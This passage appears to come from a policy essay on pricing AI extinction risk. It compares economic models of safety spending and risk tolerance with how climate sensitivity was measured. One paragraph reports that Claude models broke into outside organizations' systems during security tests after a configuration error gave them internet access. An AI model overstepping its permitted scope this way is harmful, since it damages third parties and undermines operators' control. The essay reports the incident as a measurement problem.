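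Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technicalities. One of those ideas was to ask how far theory and experience limit the worst case. Astronomers know a lot about asteroid orbits and past collisions, and he estimated that a catastrophic impact was about 10,000 times less likely than his 20°C climate disaster over the same two centuries. He listed "runaway computer systems" among other dangers but thought climate change was the most critical, though he admitted this might be little more than intuition. Theory and experience do little to limit the worst case for AI, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes and no accepted theory of how bad one could be.

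The theorem does not show that extinction has an infinite price. The infinity comes from survivors so poor that an extra dollar has almost unlimited value to them, and extinction leaves no survivors. If the value of humanity's future is finite, the expected loss from a chance of extinction is also finite.

### Several catastrophes at once

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows why governments facing more than one possible catastrophe can't assess large ones separately. In one example, two catastrophes will each halve future consumption unless society prevents them. Preventing either one costs 35 percent of consumption, now and later. With an η of 2 and no discounting, people would give up as much as 40 percent to prevent either one alone, so each project passes a cost-benefit test by itself.

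| Choice | Total welfare |
|---|---|
| Prevent neither | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | −4.73 |

Preventing only one is best. People would give up 60 rather than 80 percent of consumption to prevent both, because someone who has already given up 40 percent feels any further sacrifice more. The second project is worth only 33 percent of their remaining consumption, which is less than it costs.

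The threat of the second catastrophe also makes preventing the first more valuable. If the first were the only threat, people would pay 33 percent to prevent it instead of 40 percent. The second threat makes them poorer on average in the future, and poorer people lose more wellbeing from a further loss.

Martin and Pindyck then apply their method to seven dangers, including pandemics, nuclear terrorism and climate change, using what they call rough numbers. Considered on its own, each danger is worth the cost of preventing it. With an η of 2, the best choice is to prevent five of them, leaving out climate change and earthquakes. With an η of 4, the best choice includes preventing climate change but leaves out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes.

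Extinction risks interact differently from these catastrophes, which all leave survivors. Suppose AI and engineered pandemics each had an independent 10 percent chance of ending humanity. Removing one risk would raise the chance of survival from 81 to 90 percent, and removing the other would then raise it to 100 percent. Removing the second risk would save more because humanity would be more likely to be around to benefit. But the people paying to remove it would already have paid to remove the first, so officials would have to consider both effects.

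### A small chance of a total loss

It is tempting to conclude that nobody can put a marginal price on extinction, because extinction is as non-marginal as a loss can be. This confuses the size of the loss with the size of the change in its probability. Suppose the future is worth V if humanity survives and nothing if it doesn't. Its expected value is (1 − p)V, so a change in p changes welfare by:

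ΔW = −Δp · V

The expected loss is p times V, so lowering p by one in a million is worth the same amount of welfare whether p starts at 10 percent or at 0.1 percent, as long as V stays the same. The curvature that complicates the pricing of climate damage affects only the calculation of V, which has to cover the whole difference in welfare between survival and extinction and so depends on what level of welfare counts as zero utility.

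Suppose, for illustration, that V is worth $10,000 trillion. The price of risk is then $10 billion for each one-in-a-million change in p, and a safety rule that costs $1 billion is worthwhile if it cuts p by more than 1 in 10 million.

Translating welfare into money does bring back some curvature, because people who pay a lot become poorer. With an η of 2, Weitzman's utility function implies that people would give up this share of their consumption to remove a risk p:

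λp / (1 + λp)

The table uses a λ of 1,000. The last row is Weitzman's own example.

| Risk removed | λ times the risk | Share of consumption people would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 9% |
| 1 in 200 | 500% | 83% |

Even a risk of 1 in 200, multiplied by λ, gives a payment five times what people have. The simple price works only if the payment is a small share of consumption. Spreading the payment over many years helps because it makes each year's share smaller.

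### What is harder about extinction

An analyst can use the value of a statistical life (VSL), multiplied by the world's population, to assess most rules, because they don't require a price for certain death. The VSL holds only for small risks, but in the lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Leigh points out that a value for small reductions in risk is often enough for policy. If a rule cuts the chance that everyone dies by one in a million, it cuts each person's risk by the same amount, which is what the VSL is meant to price. A high starting risk makes only a modest difference. If that chance starts at 10 percent, people would pay about 11 percent more for the same small cut, because money they keep is worth nothing to them if they die. The method fails when the decision itself involves a large risk, such as whether to allow a technology with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone.

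Adding up what individuals would pay also treats deaths as independent. If 8 billion people each face an independent one-in-a-million risk, about 8,000 will die. If they all share one such risk, the expected number is still 8,000, but either no one dies or all 8 billion do. For people who care only about their own safety, the two risks are equally bad, so the sum of their payments is correct. But it leaves out whatever people would pay for humanity to continue. A planner who dislikes risk in the overall outcome, as in the alternative model by Bommier and colleagues, would also pay more to avoid the shared risk.

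Because extinction would leave nobody to compensate, governments can't rely on lawsuits to prevent it. A corrective tax avoids this problem because it changes what companies do beforehand, whether or not anyone compensates the victims. Living people could also receive payment in advance for bearing a risk, as roofers do through their wages. Nobody can pay future generations this way, but a government could spend the tax revenue on reducing some other extinction risk by the same amount, which would leave those generations as likely to exist as before.

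The most serious difficulty is that a per-unit tax requires p to rise smoothly with the taxed activity. Leigh assumes this when he writes the extinction probability as a smooth function of dangerous capability and defenses. A threshold may not be a problem if nobody knows where it is. If a disaster would occur at some unknown point between 0 and 1,000 units of activity, and every point is equally likely, each extra unit adds 1 in 1,000 to the risk. Climate modelers treat tipping points in this way. In the model that Cai describes, the chance of tipping rises smoothly as the temperature climbs above a certain level.

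This reply depends on many small units and wide uncertainty about where the threshold is. Suppose instead that experts believe the danger begins somewhere between 900 and 910 units. At 500 units, the slope is zero, so the right tax on one more unit is also zero and doesn't reflect the danger ahead. A single large training run could raise the total from 850 to 950 units, crossing that whole range at once. A cap on the activity might then work better than a price.

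Marginal damage can also be low because the harm can no longer be prevented. In the climate model, the SCC is high before a tipping point because each ton makes tipping more likely. It drops as soon as the system tips, even though most of the damage is still to come. Similarly, if AI developers had already made a catastrophe unavoidable, the correct price for one more unit of dangerous activity would be close to zero.

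## What do economists get when they price AI extinction risk?

The simplest price takes one multiplication. About 330 million people live in the United States, and federal agencies use a value of a statistical life (VSL) of roughly $10 million. A one-in-a-million cut in the extinction probability (p) is therefore worth:

330 million × $10 million × 1/1,000,000 = $3.3 billion

At this price per unit of risk, a safety rule that costs $1 billion is worthwhile if it lowers p by more than about 0.3 in a million.

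The sum leaves out everyone outside the United States. If those 7.7 billion people had an average VSL of $2 million, they would add about $15 billion. The sum also gives no value to people not yet born. It ignores the benefits of AI too, so an analyst judging a rule that slows AI down has to count any delayed medicines or lost income as a cost.

### Jones's model of safety spending

How much a government should spend to reduce a risk depends on both the price put on that risk and how much the spending would reduce it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) combines the two. Jones got the idea from Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He doesn't claim this was the right amount.

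In the model, people split their income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of T years, and either kills everyone or passes. If people spend x, the risk is:

p(x) = (1 − φ) · p₀ + φ · p₀ · e^(−αx)

Here p₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α is how effective the spending is. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before, and no amount of spending can lower the risk p below (1 − φ)p₀.

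People should keep spending until the last dollar costs them as much wellbeing as it saves. Jones rearranges this condition into a product of three factors:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × p × value of life

In the equation, s is the share of income spent on safety, and effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk p falls when that spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is the VSL divided by a year's consumption per person, or $10 million / $56,000, which is about 180. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side of the equation is 1.8 percent, so people should spend a little under 2 percent of their income on safety.

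For the full calculation, Jones uses these inputs:

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending, p₀ | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove, φ | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the danger comes, T | 10 | 5–20 |

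He sets η at 2, discounts the future at 1 percent a year, and at first gives later generations no weight.

With the baseline inputs, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Halving either the risk or the VSL lowers this to 8.3 percent. Jones also ran the model 10 million times, drawing the inputs at random from the ranges in the table, and got an average of 8.1 percent. The baseline result and this average are easy to confuse. The conclusion of a January 2025 draft by Jones describes the baseline inputs but gives the answer as "more than 8%".

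The average is lower partly because the best amount is zero in a third of the runs. Jones gives an approximate rule for when this happens:

(share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes) × T × (value of removing all the removable risk) < 1

The last term is in years of GDP. In ten years a 40-year-old will have about 30 years left instead of 40, so after discounting, Jones lowers the value of life from 180 to about 120. Half of a 1 percent risk is then worth 0.6 years of GDP, and the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and people should spend nothing. They should also spend nothing if p₀ is 0.1 percent.

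Jones also tries giving some weight to one later generation, the same size as today's population. This raises the baseline from 15.8 to 29.5 percent. The simulations change as follows:

| Simulation | Average share of GDP | Runs with no spending | Runs with at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now, risk of 0–2% | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| One later generation added | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
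| Only people alive now, risk of 0–10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

### A problem with the baseline

Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP. That is more than twice the 0.6 years of GDP that Jones estimates removing all of the removable risk would be worth to people.

The units seem mismatched, because Jones credits the spending with ten years of effect but compares its cost with one year of consumption. This can be checked against slides Jones presented in August 2025, which give the baseline effect of spending a whole year's GDP as a fall in risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each person, while a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person.

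If the cost covers all ten years, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero, but the formula gives 8.3 percent of GDP for a risk of 5 percent and 15.8 percent for a risk of 10 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Giving weight to one later generation would also justify spending a few percent of GDP a year, even at a risk of 1 percent. Jones's conclusion that governments should spend heavily may well be right, but only if we depart from his baseline by assuming a higher risk, more effective spending or some concern for later generations.

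A smaller program could quite plausibly achieve more per dollar. In the slides, Jones calls $100 billion a year, a third of 1 percent of US GDP, "straightforward to justify." If each one-in-a-million cut in p is worth $3.3 billion, spending $100 billion has to cut p by about 30 in a million to be worthwhile. Jones's baseline formula implies a cut of only about 12 in a million, but he chose its numbers by asking what a whole year's GDP would achieve. That is a poor guide to the first $100 billion, because a sensible government would start with the cheapest and most promising projects.

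### What asteroid defense implies

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk but doubts the size of Jones's estimates. Jones draws on the VSL, which comes from risks such as car accidents, and on Covid-19, which did not threaten extinction either. To apply them to extinction, Jones has to assume that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths.

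Chevalier looks instead at what the US government has spent to guard against asteroids, which could cause extinction. She estimates the yearly risk of a collision that would destroy the United States or much of it at 2.4 in a million, and guesses that NASA's program has halved it. Over ten years, that lowers the risk to each of 340 million people by 12 in a million, saving about 4,100 lives in expectation. She estimates the program's cost at a generous $3 billion, so the government paid about $0.75 million per life saved. Jones's comparable figure is $7.5 million. At $0.75 million per life, a one-in-a-million cut in p would be worth about $250 million instead of $3.3 billion.

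Chevalier's estimate is probably too low. About two-fifths of the 2.4 in a million comes from smaller asteroids that could destroy a city, and she counts each of these as if it would kill the whole US population. Counting only the largest asteroids raises the figure to about $1.2 million per life. She also assumes that another dollar would have bought as much safety as the dollars already spent. She acknowledges that if it would have bought less, the implied value of a life is higher.

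Even $1.2 million is far below the VSL, but low spending doesn't prove that people put a low value on survival. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which 60 percent of Americans wanted asteroid defense to be NASA's highest priority. She suggests that voters may find it hard to judge very small probabilities, and that countries may leave the work to one another. Neither explanation would mean that Americans value American lives less. She also raises the possibility that people think extinction is less bad than the sum of the deaths, which would lower the price. Some people would pay extra for humanity to continue, and counting that would raise the price.

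So the asteroid figures are better evidence of what governments will pay than of what they should. They suggest that governments are unlikely to spend on the scale Jones discusses, especially since AI, unlike asteroid defense, offers large profits to countries that take less care.

### How much risk is growth worth?

The 2025 model assumes that companies will develop AI. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks whether they should. Using AI would speed up growth but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. In a 2023 working version, Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking when the alternative is a world without AI in which consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year.

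| η | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The big drop between the first two rows occurs because utility is bounded (wellbeing has a ceiling) when η is above 1, but not when it is 1. Jones values a year of an average American's life at six times her yearly consumption. With an η of 2, she already has six-sevenths of the wellbeing that any amount of money could give her. Infinite wealth would add only the last seventh, and ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that without AI. The remaining gain justifies only a small risk of extinction.

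Longer lives can justify more risk because their value doesn't run into this ceiling. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model, and the second century of life is worth about as much as the first. Someone who would otherwise die of cancer may reasonably accept some risk of dying from AI. When Jones gives the future more weight, he finds that an AI that makes everyone infinitely rich and halves the death rate is worth an extinction risk of about 90 percent. In that case the birth rate stays the same while fewer people die, so a successful gamble would also lead to a much larger population.

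I would not be surprised by such a high number if dangerous AI were the only route to longer lives, but there may be others.

If a few more years of safety research would bring the same medicines at a lower risk, going ahead now saves only the people who would die during the delay. Jones mentions that waiting may be the better choice. He also notes that his calculation treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and that many people would disagree.

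### Why Growiec and Prettner accept so little risk

Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question and get a much lower limit. They assume that AI would raise growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, with a discount rate of 3 percent and an η of 1.5. Their planner would accept an immediate, one-off extinction risk only if it were below 0.28 percent. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would develop AI only if extinction were at least 196 years away. With an η of 1, the limit on the one-off risk rises to 45 percent, and with an η of 2 it falls to about 1 in 87,000.

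Much of the gap between Growiec and Prettner's results and Jones's comes from how they normalize utility. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which is roughly like assuming that a life on $1 a year is just worth living. With an η of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. If Growiec and Prettner used Jones's value for a year of life and kept all their other assumptions, their limit would be about 16 percent.

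The 0.28 percent figure is therefore much too sensitive to use as a safety standard. Workers' choices about risky jobs support a value closer to Jones's, but those choices are not evidence of what later generations are worth.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people would pay to make AI safe if nobody could stop its development. With an η of 1, people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. The economy in this scenario grows by 30 percent a year, so the sacrifice would set them back by only about seven years of growth. At today's growth rate, it would set them back much further.

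### Counting only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments can justify far more spending on safety without settling what future people are worth. Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's long-term future, often argue that extinction would prevent an enormous number of good lives. Shulman and Thornley think this argument is a poor basis for policy in a democracy because it could require people today to accept heavy taxes and lose public services for tiny cuts in risk, which most voters would refuse.

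They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They propose a set of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that these would cut the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then goes as follows:

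1. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
2. For 330 million Americans, this saves about 181,500 expected lives.
3. At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

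About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the measures pass a cost-benefit test even if benefits to everyone else are ignored. With a value of a statistical life of $11.8 million, a 3 percent discount rate and a 0.5 percentage point reduction in risk, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

These are cautious assumptions about money, but the cut in risk is a guess. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit what people know about ours and claiming, perhaps correctly, that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000. Their guess makes each dollar of safety spending about 20 times as effective as in Jones's baseline, if the year of GDP he uses is US GDP. This difference matters more than anything the three of them assume about the value of a life.

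The total is also of little use for judging AI on its own, because AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost. At their lowest valuation, that $10 billion would be worth spending if it cut the chance of catastrophe by about 15 in a million. Whether readers believe it would is likely to depend on how promising they already think AI safety research is.

Counting only people alive today also makes a disaster that kills 99 percent of people count as almost as bad as extinction, even though the survivors might rebuild. A government using this method would spend little on refuges, which would save few people now but could allow humanity to recover. Shulman and Thornley propose also counting whatever citizens would pay for moral reasons. If each American would give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects. They expect this to achieve most of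 what a much larger longtermist budget would, because the government would fund the best projects first.

They also leave out the benefits to other countries. Including those benefits would strengthen the case, and countries that shared the cost could afford measures too expensive for the United States alone.

### From a price to a charge on a developer

In his slides, Jones asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI, and spend the revenue on safety research. A corrective charge for a particular training run or deployment would be:

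charge = Δp × V

V is the value of avoiding certain extinction, extrapolated from small risks. With the simple American sum, it is $3,300 trillion. Δp is how much the run changes the probability of extinction. The table shows the charge for three invented values of Δp.

| Increase in p from one run | Charge at Chevalier's $0.75 million per life | Charge at $10 million per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | $250,000 | $3.3 million |
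| 1 in 1 million | $250 million | $3.3 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $25 billion | $330 billion |

Choosing between the two values of a life changes the charge by a factor of about 13. Moving from the first row to the last changes it by a factor of 100,000. None of these economists estimates which row applies to any real AI model. Jones models the risk from AI as a whole, and only safety spending changes that risk in his formula. Shulman and Thornley estimate the effect of a government program, not of a company's product.

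Dividing the total risk among developers wouldn't solve this. Suppose AI brings a 1 percent risk over ten years, during which companies carry out 200 large training runs. An equal share is 50 in a million per run, or a charge of $165 billion. But if one company canceled its run, a rival might train a similar model three months later. If that delay let safety researchers lower p by one in a million, then the run's true effect would be to raise p by that amount, and the right charge would be $3.3 billion. The charge could be negative, for example if the company used its new model mainly to find and fix dangerous flaws in other AI systems.

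## Does AI risk have anything like climate sensitivity?

To charge a developer for raising the extinction probability (p), a regulator needs to know how much one more unit of AI activity raises it. The equivalent for carbon is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Modelers use it to estimate how much a given number of tons of emissions will raise temperatures.

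The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate panel, puts its best estimate at 3°C. It also gives a figure that is easier to apply to a single ton. Every 1,000 billion tons of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. ("Likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent.) The relation is close to a straight line up to at least 2°C of warming, so one ton adds:

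0.45°C / 10^12 = 4.5 × 10^−13 °C

In the DICE-2023 damage function, one more degree costs a $100 trillion economy about $1.04 trillion a year when warming is already 1.5°C. One more ton therefore does about 47 cents of damage a year. The likely range is 28 to 66 cents, because the estimate of warming per ton is uncertain by a factor of a little over two.

### How scientists narrowed the range

| Assessment | Likely range for climate sensitivity |
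|---|---|
| US National Academy of Sciences, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C |
| IPCC, 1990, 1995 and 2001 | 1.5–4.5°C |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5°C |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4°C |

After 34 years of research, the estimated range of climate sensitivity was the same as at the start. The IPCC then halved the width of the range in its 2021 report, drawing on four kinds of evidence that broadly agreed: the physics of feedbacks such as clouds, the recorded warming, the climates of the distant past, and emergent constraints. To find an emergent constraint, researchers look for an observable quantity that correlates with sensitivity across many climate models, then measure it in the real world.

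Earlier estimates of climate sensitivity from the thermometer record were lower than those from other evidence. Researchers found that the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean, where warming sets off strong amplifying feedbacks, had warmed relatively little since 1870. They expect both regions to warm more in future, so the record understates the eventual response.

A similar correction, in the other direction, came in January 2026. New reconstructions of the Pliocene, a warm period about 3 million years ago with roughly today's carbon dioxide level, had implied a sensitivity of 4.8°C. Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2026) found that smaller ice sheets and different topography and vegetation had amplified the Pliocene's warming in ways that don't apply now (*Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming*). After correcting for this and for a similar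 effect in the last ice age, they get 2.8°C, with a 66 percent range of 2.4°C to 3.4°C. Satellite measurements count against models with low sensitivity, according to the Frontiers Planet Prize's *Constraints on low climate sensitivity models*, and many high-sensitivity models match those measurements well. The IPCC still can't rule out values above 5°C.

### What new evidence should do to a policymaker

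Better evidence doesn't always make people more willing to pay. Freeman, Groom and colleagues, in *Beliefs, evidence, and climate action* (2026), study how policymakers should react to the IPCC's changing ranges. In their model, the amount a policymaker would pay to prevent all future climate damage rises with the average of T², where T is climate sensitivity:

E[T²] = (average of T)² + variance of T

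Variance measures how spread out the possible values are. It matters because damage rises faster than temperature. The table uses numbers from the working paper *Updating climate beliefs based on latest IPCC report points to increased willingness* (2025), and the last column is calculated from them.

| Belief about climate sensitivity | Average | Standard deviation | E[T²] |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC 2013, taken at face value | 3.2°C | 2.0°C | 14.2 |
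| IPCC 2021, taken at face value | 3.3°C | 0.8°C | 11.5 |
| A skeptic who has read neither | 2.0°C | 2.0°C | 8.0 |
| The skeptic after reading only the 2013 report | 2.5°C | 1.2°C | 7.6 |
| The skeptic after reading only the 2021 report | 3.1°C | 0.7°C | 10.1 |

A policymaker who adopts the IPCC's view should be willing to pay less after the 2021 report than after the 2013 one, because the worst outcomes have become less likely. The skeptic combines each report with what she already believed, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. The 2013 report gets a weight of 68 percent and the 2021 report gets 92 percent. The 2013 report raises the warming she expects, but it also makes her more certain, so she is willing to pay slightly less. The 2021 report raises E[T²], the expected square of warming, by about a quarter.

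Freeman and colleagues assume that the skeptic accepts the IPCC's stated uncertainty and updates without error. *Skeptic priors and climate consensus* (McDermott, 2021), an earlier study, used the temperature record itself and found that the data outweigh all but the most extreme prior beliefs.

The arithmetic is simpler for extinction because the expected loss is proportional to its probability, p, so only the average estimate of p matters. If half the credible estimates are 10 percent and half are 0.1 percent, the average is about 5 percent, and a regulator would set the same price as if everyone agreed on 5 percent. But evidence that ruled out the high estimates would cut the price to a fiftieth, and evidence that ruled out the low ones would double it. Research that could show which estimates are right would therefore be extremely valuable, so it matters why climate scientists could do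 such research on climate sensitivity.

Climate scientists had a common unit, the ton, and a stable causal law, because the physics that links carbon dioxide to heat is the same now as in the Pliocene. They could observe the climate repeatedly, and their lines of evidence could fail separately, so a mistake about ancient ice sheets would not affect satellite measurements.

### Training compute and pretraining loss

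The most obvious unit for AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Operations are easy to define and easy for the developer to count, but the same number of them produces a more capable model every year.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan adds that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high, so outsiders can't reliably measure compute either. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A tax on compute could therefore slow development without measuring danger. If algorithms became twice as efficient each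 year, a developer could reach the same capability after five years with a thirty-second of the compute, and would pay a thirty-second of the tax.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that takes algorithms into account. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki wants developers to compare models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Perplexity is another form of the same quantity. Developers would agree on common limits and not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

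Kaplan welcomes the proposal but points out that loss doesn't capture the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model to solve problems and write code. The Japanese news site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), reproduces some of the figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
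| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss but scores 12 points below o3. Three Anthropic models with nearly identical losses score 130, 133 and 140. Each company measures loss with its own code, so only the trends are comparable. A developer can also shift its measured loss by changing how it trains or tests a model. A limit on loss might push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

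Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates the size of the problem for models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, capability scores rise over time about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (the 95 percent range is 35 to 75 percent). He isn't sure this result applies to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, the relation between loss and capability changes so quickly that a price per unit of loss would soon be out of date.

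### Capability scores and incident counts

A regulator could measure capability directly instead of inputs. The index in the table is one of several measures that combine many tests. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts models of different ages on one scale, and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a new method that better justifies the index's uncertainty estimates. The nonprofit METR uses a more intuitive unit, the time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI model completes about half the time. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), AI agents can already rebuild some complex programs without seeing the original code, which would take people weeks.

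These measures come closest to the repeated observation that climate scientists rely on, and they would let a regulator adjust a compute tax to account for better algorithms. But they measure only what a model can do. A model that can do a week's worth of programming could be used to repair a hospital's records or to break into them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model rather than its output, because harm also depends on who uses a model, against whom, and what happens next. Nobody has shown that ten more points on a capability index add a fixed amount of damage, let alone a fixed amount to p.

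Incidents are closer to harm, but the number found depends on how thoroughly people search. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

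The incident rate is about 1 in 47,000 in the first search and 1 in 120 million in the last. Both rates are correct, but the larger set includes much activity in which a break-in was never likely. All four cases happened in tests that the same outside partner built. In those tests, Claude was told it was in a simulation, but a configuration error connected it to the internet. Fixing that error could lower the count without making the next model safer. A climate scientist who adds thermometers gets a better estimate of the same temperature, but a company that searches more transcripts may report more incidents and look more dangerous than a rival that didn't search.

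### Asking the experts

That leaves expert judgment. The largest recent study of this kind is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts assessed 24 types of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, where experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, and can then revise their answers over several rounds.

The experts' highest average estimate was a 21.5 percent chance (95 percent interval, 16.9 to 26.4 percent) that dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons development, would cause a catastrophe within five years. When they assumed practical safety measures were in place, the number of risks with more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to 5. This comparison estimates the effect of a policy, but only for a whole package of measures, not for one more unit of anything.

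The study's thresholds for catastrophe are also far below extinction. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, and $100 billion in losses equals 10,000 deaths at $10 million per statistical life. Two experts who gave the same probability could therefore have been thinking of disasters whose costs differ by a factor of 100. The researchers acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that the averages summarize what experts believe, not how often such disasters happen. The narrow interval around 21.5 percent doesn't show that those beliefs are accurate, because a large panel can agree closely and still be wrong.

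The researchers cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent. That is close enough to the 5 or 10 percent in the survey Jones cites to help decide whether the danger deserves attention, but neither figure is an estimate of how much one training run changes the risk. The 272 answers also provide less evidence than 272 independent estimates would, because most experts have read the same arguments and seen the same models. The Delphi method clears up misunderstandings by showing experts one another's reasoning, but this makes their final answers less independent.

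### Modeling an attack step by step

Experts may do better if they answer smaller questions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this, developed at SaferAI, a research organization, and tested mostly on cyberattacks.

They start by choosing scenarios, each with a particular kind of attacker, target and method. They then break each scenario into four quantities and multiply them:

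yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack has several stages that must all work, so its chance of success is itself a product of the chances for each stage. Experts first estimate every quantity assuming attackers make little or no use of AI. They then estimate how the quantities would change if attackers had a model that could pass a given benchmark task, which makes a test score evidence about each stage of the attack. Every expert gives a most likely value and a range. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from those ranges to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

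Here is a simplified case, with invented figures, for criminals who lock up a company's data and demand a ransom:

| Quantity | Without AI | With a model that passes the test |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of getting in | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of staying undetected | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of locking the data | 50% | 50% |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $1 million |
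| Expected yearly damage | $200 million | $360 million |

The model adds $160 million of damage a year. This is a marginal damage in the same sense as the social cost of carbon, and a regulator could compare it with the cost of a safeguard. The breakdown also shows where a safeguard would help most. If better monitoring cut the chance of staying undetected from 40 to 20 percent, total damage would halve to $180 million a year, less than it would be without AI.

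The estimates still come from people, and multiplying them compounds their errors. If all six quantities in the right-hand column were 30 percent too high, the result would be nearly five times too high. But Murray and colleagues' estimates have the advantage that they can eventually be proved wrong. If experts predict a tenfold rise in losses and insurers see no rise, the experts have to revise their numbers. So far, there is too little data on harm from AI to check most such models. The researchers hope to extend the method to biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but don't claim that it works for diffuse harms such as job losses.

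Specialists don't yet agree on how to model AI risk. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modeling, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, finds no consensus on what the state of the art is. Nuclear engineers have estimated the chance of a meltdown since the 1970s by listing the ways in which pumps, valves and operators can fail. There is no such list for a general-purpose AI model, and its mistakes can look like correct answers.

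The workshop paper compares the SaferAI method with one that uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked events whose probabilities change as new evidence comes in. A network can represent the fact that an attacker who gets in easily is probably also good at hiding, which a simple product ignores. It also requires many more estimates from experts, who find them hard to make. Jackson and colleagues don't choose between the two, and leave open how to validate either. (Several of them, including Murray, also worked on the SaferAI method.)

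### What an outside reviewer can check

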